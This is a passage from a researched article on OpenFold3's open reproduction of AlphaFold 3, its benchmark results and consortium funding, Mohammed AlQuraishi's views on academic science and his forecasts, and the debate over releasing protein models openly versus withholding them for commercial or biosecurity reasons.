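More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising Nature for publishing the work without the details needed to check or use it. They wrote that the amount of disclosure would have suited an announcement on a company website. DeepMind raised the limit to 20 predictions a day and promised to release the weights to academics within six months. According to Understanding AI, when DeepMind released them it kept the right to refuse anyone access, barred commercial use, and forbade researchers to fine-tune the model or train other models on its output.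 Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, had told Nature that the company was balancing access for scientists against Alphabet's own drug business.

The protest gave academics access to the weights, but drug companies still could not use them, and no one could retrain the model. Several groups set out to copy it. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, an MIT laboratory released Boltz-1 that November, and ByteDance built Protenix. OpenFold3, named to match AlphaFold 3 (there was no OpenFold2), was released only as a preview, on 28 October 2025.

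### Building OpenFold3

The delay came partly from the size of the job, because AlphaFold 3's training set includes millions of predicted structures and OpenFold had to make its own. According to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, the team used the original OpenFold to predict two structures for each of 13 million protein sequences and kept the one with higher confidence.

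The model was also harder to train. AlphaFold 3 covers proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that these "are often in contention", so a change that helps one can harm another. The first OpenFold had largely worked on its first training run, while this one needed "nursing". Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, told Science News that some important settings were known only to AlphaFold 3's creators.

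In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an updated model, OpenFold3-preview2, with its training data, weights, training code and evaluation scripts, under permissive licences. The team trained it for longer than the previous version, on 256 processors, and fixed several bugs. One bug had made the code multiply the identity numbers of two chains instead of checking whether they were the same. The team compared the model with AlphaFold 3 on proteins and complexes published after the training data's cutoff date.

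| What the model predicts | OpenFold3-preview2 against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Level or ahead |
| Single DNA or RNA molecules | Slightly behind |
| Protein with protein | Slightly behind |
| Protein with DNA | Slightly behind |
| Protein with RNA | Level or ahead |
| Protein with small molecule | Behind |
| Antibody with its target | Behind, and gains less from repeated attempts |

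Most of the differences in the first five rows are within statistical variation. The RNA result is a little disappointing, because the team had presented the first preview on OpenFold's page as the only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, though that comparison used different test sets. The team later discovered that a software fault had lowered the chemical quality of the predicted RNA structures used in training, but did not measure the effect.

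For small molecules, part of the gap between OpenFold3 and AlphaFold 3 comes from how OpenFold3 ranks its predictions. The model makes 25 predictions for each complex and ranks them by its own confidence. The gap shrinks if evaluators instead pick the prediction closest to the true structure, which means OpenFold3 often produces a good structure but fails to rank it first. Users who don't know the true structure have to rely on the model's ranking, so the larger gap is the one that matters in practice.

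The first preview was also weakest on antibodies, according to *OpenFold3*, a summary of its results by the software vendor Neurosnap. Antibodies are commercially important, and the OpenFold Consortium has made them a main priority for 2026.

### Where OpenFold3 stands in late 2026

OpenFold3 has not reached parity with AlphaFold 3. The OpenFold3 Team writes that no reproduction of AlphaFold 3 has matched it on every type of molecule. In May 2026 the project still listed full parity as upcoming, and in August OpenFold described the model as a preview in its documentation.

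Boltz-2 is OpenFold3's closest match among open models. The two are about equal on small molecules, even though Boltz-2 was trained on more recent data. Boltz-2 does slightly better on complexes that resemble its training data, and OpenFold3 seems to do better on the least familiar ones. But Boltz-2 came out in June 2025, before even the first OpenFold3 preview, and scientists who needed an open model had already adopted it.

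ESMFold2 is probably better than both AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3-preview2 on antibodies. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that released ESMFold2 in May, found that it beat AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v1 at predicting how proteins bind each other and how antibodies bind their targets. Tamarind Bio, which hosts these models for customers, repeated such tests and confirmed in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that ESMFold2 and two other open models now outperform AlphaFold 3. Neither source compares ESMFold2 directly with OpenFold3, but OpenFold3-preview2 trails AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Even if OpenFold3 matched AlphaFold 3, which dates from 2024, it would no longer be at the front of the field.

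OpenBind-0 is more a derivative of OpenFold3 than a competitor. AlQuraishi helps lead OpenBind, the British project behind it, which aims to create a large public dataset of drugs bound to proteins. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*, he explained that the dataset is needed because AlphaFold 2 could learn from decades of experimental protein structures, but no equivalent exists for protein–drug complexes. OpenBind-0 was released in August 2026 and, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*, uses a nearly final OpenFold3 architecture. It was trained on public structures up to June 2025, while the training data for OpenFold3-preview2 stopped at 2021.

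*New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports results on new experimental structures that were not used to train the model. A result counts as a success if any of 25 predictions is right.

- On a protease from the virus EV-A71, OpenBind-0 succeeded 92.2% of the time.
- On the enzyme FatA it managed 28.2%, about double OpenFold3-preview2's 14.5%, while a version of Protenix reached 39.4%.
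- On the enzymes that copy the genomes of dengue and Zika viruses, no model passed 10%.

According to Tamarind Bio, the four extra years of data helped mainly where they included something similar to the test case. The dengue and Zika enzymes are flexible and unlike anything in the training set, and models often put the drug in the wrong pocket. The 2024 paper had warned of roughly this problem. OpenFold could use co-evolution to roughly predict folds absent from its training data. Small molecules provide no co-evolutionary signal, and Wankowicz's description of a model that relies on similar cases fits much better there.

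### The consortium

A university laboratory could not have paid for this alone. AlQuraishi's NIH grant is listed at $411,250. Mallory Tollefson, OpenFold's business development manager, valued the donated computing at about $17 million, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset cost around $15 million to make. The $17 million and $15 million overlap because much of the computing was used to make the dataset.

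OpenFold is funded through the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit project hosted by the Open Molecular Software Foundation. Its members include Bayer, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Novo Nordisk, according to NVIDIA, which contributes engineers to OpenFold3. Members give money, computing time and advice. In return, they get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities, and their scientists can test the models on private data and report what fails. Drug companies join mainly because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI.

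Understanding AI argues that the project is cheap for its members by dividing the $17 million by 37, which gives about $460,000 each. That figure isn't the membership fee, which Understanding AI doesn't report. Some of the computing came from outside the drug industry, including from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Bristol.

AlQuraishi leads the scientific work, and his laboratory develops the model with the consortium. Others help run the organisation. Its chair, Sherman, is chief innovation officer at the drug company PsiThera. Bouatta is now an advisor, and Jan Domanski is senior science lead. Jennifer Wei, a former Google employee, is technical co-leader of OpenFold3, according to the October 2025 announcement carried by AM 920 The Answer. The technical report credits 64 people, 16 of them in the core team, including Lin and Lee, who built Genie 2.

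OpenFold releases its finished models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but one branch of the work is not public. Only about 2% of the structures in public databases include a drug-like molecule, while drug companies hold thousands more privately. Five companies therefore agreed in 2025 to train OpenFold3 on this private data through Apheris, a Berlin company and consortium member. Each trains a copy of the model on 4,000 to 8,000 of its own protein–drug structures and sends Apheris the trained copy but not the structures. Apheris merges the copies and returns the merged model for further rounds of training.

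The merged model will have been trained on about 20,000 complexes that no academic can see, and only the companies that supplied data will be able to use it. If the private data improves predictions as much as the companies hope, the best version of OpenFold3 for drug design will not be publicly available.

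## Public views on academic science, open models and misuse

AlQuraishi wrote about the gap between universities and technology companies years before he started OpenFold. When the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton sold his start-up to Google in early 2013, AlQuraishi discussed the sale on his blog. Another blogger, pbokelly (2013), reposted part of his argument in *What Hinton's Google Move Says About the Future of Machine Learning*. Before Hinton, Sebastian Thrun had left Stanford to run Google's self-driving car project, and Matt Welsh had given up tenure at Harvard. Andrew Ng, who had led projects at Google, had told a conference panel that machine learning on this scale took industrial engineering skills that universities, including Stanford, didn't have.

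AlQuraishi also said that a neural network's performance doesn't rise in proportion to its data and computing power, so a method that looks poor on a small dataset may do much better on a large one. A laboratory with few computers could therefore discard a good idea without learning that it was good. He expected the research to move to companies. *Google Adds Another AI Academic to the Mix* (Murrell, 2013) reports that he compared this to the last century, when computer development moved from government-funded universities to industry. He warned that academic machine learning would struggle to stay relevant without serious computing power.

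### The 2018 essay

In 2018, DeepMind won CASP13 with a team of about ten people. Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, had been working on protein structure prediction for decades. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi called the result "a serious indictment of academic science." He described the mood at the meeting as existential angst and admitted that he shared it, having done poorly at CASP13 himself.

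The first reason AlQuraishi gave for academic groups falling behind AlphaFold was secrecy. Groups guarded their discoveries until the CASP results came out, so the field pooled its knowledge only once every two years, while machine learning researchers shared theirs every few months. For example, Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict distances between amino acids but folded its proteins with fairly simple software. Yang Zhang's group had much better folding software but used cruder predictions of only whether two amino acids were in contact. AlQuraishi thought a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but nobody tried it because the groups were competing and working largely in secret.

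He also blamed a lack of software engineers, whom academic laboratories almost never employ at competitive salaries. DeepMind's final method was simple, but he doubted the team would have found it without the people and computers to try many complicated ones first. This was an example from his own field of the problem he had warned about in 2013.

He was harsher about drug companies. Some had private collections of crystal structures that rivalled the Protein Data Bank for certain protein families, yet they had done almost no research on prediction methods. He asked readers to imagine a drug company entering an image recognition contest and beating every technology firm. He wrote that pharmaceutical executives were "clueless, rudderless, and asleep at the helm," and that the most ambitious researchers would now go to DeepMind instead of Roche.

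The journal Bioinformatics later published a peer-reviewed version of the essay without this commentary. The newsletter Understanding AI still quoted the commentary years later, and the commentary probably did more than the technical half to make him the field's reluctant spokesman. In the sequel, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that writing it had felt at times like an obligation, and he urged readers to seek a broad range of views.

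### How well the indictment holds up

AlQuraishi was angrier than his own evidence warranted. The first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for only about a third of the CASP13 targets. Zhang's group was not far behind when the easier targets, those with a known related structure, were included. At the previous CASP, academic groups had improved by about as much in absolute terms, from a lower starting point, and hardly anyone outside the field had noticed.

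He also credited academics with the underlying ideas. AlphaFold drew on about seven years of university work on co-evolution. Xu's group had built the first serious deep network for predicting contacts. A few weeks before the CASP13 results, the group posted a paper on predicting distances, an idea DeepMind seemed to have had independently. Xu replied to the essay in the comments, and AlQuraishi added a note at the top recommending those replies. He estimated that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, so he thought academic groups should be able to catch up with much of it fairly soon.

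The best defence of the drug companies also comes from AlQuraishi. Two years later he explained that structure prediction would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes in later stages of development. AlphaFold 2 also predicted the structures of proteins without a drug attached, while medicinal chemists usually need to see the two together. A company that declined to fund structure prediction in 2015 may therefore have judged its commercial value correctly. AlQuraishi answered that a strong basic research group attracts talent and supplies ideas to the rest of the company, as DeepMind does for Google. That is a reasonable argument for having such a group, but it doesn't make protein folding the obvious subject for it to study.

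### What he changed his mind about after CASP14

In 2020 AlQuraishi put more weight on organisation, though he credited the individual members of the AlphaFold team first and the way they worked second. They were experienced professionals with few administrative duties and a single goal, and they listed 18 joint first authors on their abstract. University researchers have to build personal reputations, and students leave once they are trained. He thought this turnover was right, because those laboratories exist to train people, but it makes concerted effort very hard.

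He suggested that funders try this "fast and focused" approach on other problems, perhaps in climate science. He didn't want all of science to work that way, because the approach suits questions that are already defined, and in most of biology, he argued, finding the question is the interesting part. Although he preferred having AlphaFold 2 now, he expected DeepMind to publish only the polished result. He thought several laboratories working on structure prediction over ten years would have published many partial ideas along the way, some of them useful elsewhere.

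His view of computing power changed more. He reviewed DeepMind's papers before publication, and in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) he wrote that many of AlphaFold 2's conceptual innovations had nothing to do with computing power or engineering. He now thought academics would have needed at least five or six years to match it. Just after CASP14 he had said ten years, and a friend had said two. OpenFold's later finding that the model learns most of what it knows early in training also suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle. Computing power became a bigger obstacle with AlphaFold 3, whose training data cost so much to reproduce, so the 2013 warning describes OpenFold3's difficulties better than it describes AlphaFold 2's success.

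AlQuraishi advised academics not to race DeepMind. He suggested they publish between CASPs, build tools that work on many problems, or choose subjects with less data and vaguer goals. He wrote that working on the same problems as DeepMind seemed redundant, and within about a year he had co-founded OpenFold, a project to rebuild DeepMind's model. OpenFold was meant to give other people a model they could retrain, and being first didn't matter, so the project conflicts less with his advice than it might appear to.

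### His forecasts

In a 2018 essay, AlQuraishi extrapolated from the recent trend that the field might reliably predict overall protein folds in two more CASPs, or four years, though elsewhere in the essay he said about five years. He warned that nobody had a real reason to expect the trend to continue. He also expected, though he didn't write it down at the time, that getting the details right for most proteins would take until the late 2020s.

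AlphaFold 2 did both in two years, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all CASP14 targets. When people on Twitter credited AlQuraishi with foreseeing this, he replied that he "most certainly had not." He had expected a typical error of 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 reached 1.6 Å in 2020. His forecast was about right for the other groups, judging by the second-best one.

His 2020 predictions about what would follow AlphaFold 2 were more accurate. He wrote that DeepMind would turn to complexes of several proteins, that AlphaFold 2 might win a Nobel Prize, and that commercial interest could keep some work on protein–drug binding "entirely locked up from view." The prize came in 2024, and AlphaFold 3 was released the same year with its code and weights initially withheld.

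For years, AlQuraishi expected a computer simulation of a whole living cell in 2050, but by February 2025 he had moved the date to 2040, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. He expects researchers to progress from single molecules to the machines they form, then to how those machines move and work. He said that "this field is moving at the speed of light" and that many people don't appreciate how quickly things are changing.

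AlQuraishi expected progress on protein folding to be slower than it was, which is a fair reason to bring forward the date for a simulated cell. But in 2020 he had explained that protein folding suited machine learning so well because it had plenty of representative data and a clear measure of success. A whole cell has far less of both. In his later interview with Understanding AI, he said simulating a cell might take decades, so he doubted that venture investors would pay for it.

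### His case for open models

In 2018 DeepMind had no plans to release AlphaFold's code, but AlQuraishi still thought the team was "in it for the science" because its members had explained their method and answered questions. When the team gave a talk with almost no detail at CASP14, he accused DeepMind of falling short of the standards of academic communication. He was "very happy" once the paper and code came out in July 2021. He also rejected the suggestion that RoseTTAFold, a competing academic model, had forced the release, saying DeepMind had planned it well before.

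By then he wanted laboratories to be able to retrain AlphaFold as well as run it, which was the purpose of OpenFold. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he made the same argument about AlphaFold 3, saying an independent copy would let people train new variants, possibly on private data. He also pointed to what researchers had learned from OpenFold about how AlphaFold 2 handles unfamiliar shapes, which nobody could have studied properly without the training code.

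These are practical arguments, and AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that openness as a principle was "not something that I thought I cared about all that much." He changed his mind as companies restricted access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and now calls himself "a bit more of a true open source advocate."

He gave this as one of two reasons for staying in academia instead of raising money for a start-up. The other was that he wanted to work on basic questions that might not make money soon. He acknowledged a downside to that choice, since he wants his work to lead to discoveries and treatments and thinks most of that now happens in industry.

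Other scientists criticized AlphaFold 3's release more forcefully. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote in their open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), that one of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The public website also could not handle new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. AlQuraishi is not on the list of endorsers dated 16 May 2024, but people kept signing after that date.

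### The case for holding models back

Developing a model like AlphaFold 3 is expensive, and its most valuable use is designing drugs. A company that gave the weights to every competitor would be funding its rivals' research, and might not fund the next model. AlQuraishi's account of DeepMind's success supports this argument, because he thought universities would have taken years longer to achieve the same result. Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions, but object to companies claiming the prestige of a scientific paper without letting other scientists check the work.

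Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that academic researchers who predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins have long kept their code private in the hope of selling it. He thinks this has held the field back for decades.

The biosecurity argument would apply even if nobody needed to make money. A tool that helps design a medicine might also help design a toxin. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy them, so a developer who later discovers a danger can't recall them. Users can also remove any safeguards built into the software.

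*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that safeguards against misuse have not kept up with protein design tools. NTI has developed a way to screen what users enter into such tools. This screening is most dependable on a server the developer controls, which is a reason to offer a tool through a website rather than as a download. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University would intervene earlier. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu discusses a proposal to control access to biological data from which models could learn extremely dangerous capabilities.

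These arguments were mixed together in the dispute over AlphaFold 3. According to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity as a reason for publishing the paper without open code. DeepMind's head of AI science had instead talked about Alphabet's drug business. The security argument may still be right, but it is weak evidence of why DeepMind withheld the model.

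### The statement he signed

AlQuraishi has taken one documented position on misuse, by signing *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a voluntary statement by scientists who work on protein design. The list of signatories, which had 186 names as of 24 April 2025, doesn't give the date he signed. He seems to have published nothing of his own on biosecurity.

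The statement grew out of a summit on AI safety that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Signatories make ten commitments, which include avoiding research likely to cause overall harm, buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards, reporting worrying conduct by other researchers, and continuing to evaluate their design software for serious risks. Each commitment comes with suggested ways to carry it out. For evaluation, these include testing a model before release and limiting its release if a serious risk can't be resolved.

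The signatories therefore accept that some models should not be fully open. But they favor openness by default, and write that the benefits of sharing methods "strongly outweigh potential risks." They add that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. Both a strong supporter of open release and someone fairly worried about misuse could comfortably sign this. Six of the eight colleagues AlQuraishi had described in 2020 as at least as capable as himself also signed, as did two Google DeepMind researchers. AlQuraishi committed himself to the ten points by signing, but readers can infer little from that about how open he would want a particular model to be.

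### Where the two sides disagree

DeepMind's decision to withhold AlphaFold 3's code and weights clearly slowed science down. Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning the published description into working code would take months. Several groups released partial copies in that time, but OpenFold3 took well over a year. By contrast, after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, other researchers quickly adapted it to design proteins and predict how they assemble. The partial copies also weaken the security case for withholding AlphaFold 3. If a well-funded group can build something similar from a published description, withholding the code and weights does little more than delay it.

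Drug companies have paid for OpenFold even though its models are given away. But OpenFold started from designs that DeepMind had already invented and tested at its own expense. No consortium of this kind has yet paid for an advance as large as AlphaFold 2, and the commercial argument for restricting models is strongest for advances of that size. That argument is a much better reason to charge companies for a model than to refuse to show a reviewer the code.

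The signatories of the 2024 statement put the main checkpoint at DNA manufacture, because a protein design can't cause harm until somebody makes the protein. Suppliers can check orders whichever model produced the design, so this works with open models too. It depends on every supplier taking part and on the screening recognising dangerous proteins designed by AI. Making screening more resilient to AI was one focus of the recommendations from the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a follow-up meeting in January 2025, which suggests that the experts there didn't think existing checks were enough.

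Decisions about what to release depend most on how dangerous the current tools are, and the evidence on that is thin. The signatories judge that the benefits of current protein design technology far outweigh the potential for harm, but they offer no measurements, and many of them build the tools. NTI is no more precise, warning that the technology could increase the potential for harm "in ways we are only beginning to understand." Testing each model before release, as the signatories propose, would provide better evidence. The results would matter more for software that designs new proteins, such as AlQuraishi's Genie models, than for software that only predicts the shapes of existing ones, although designers also use predictors to check their work.
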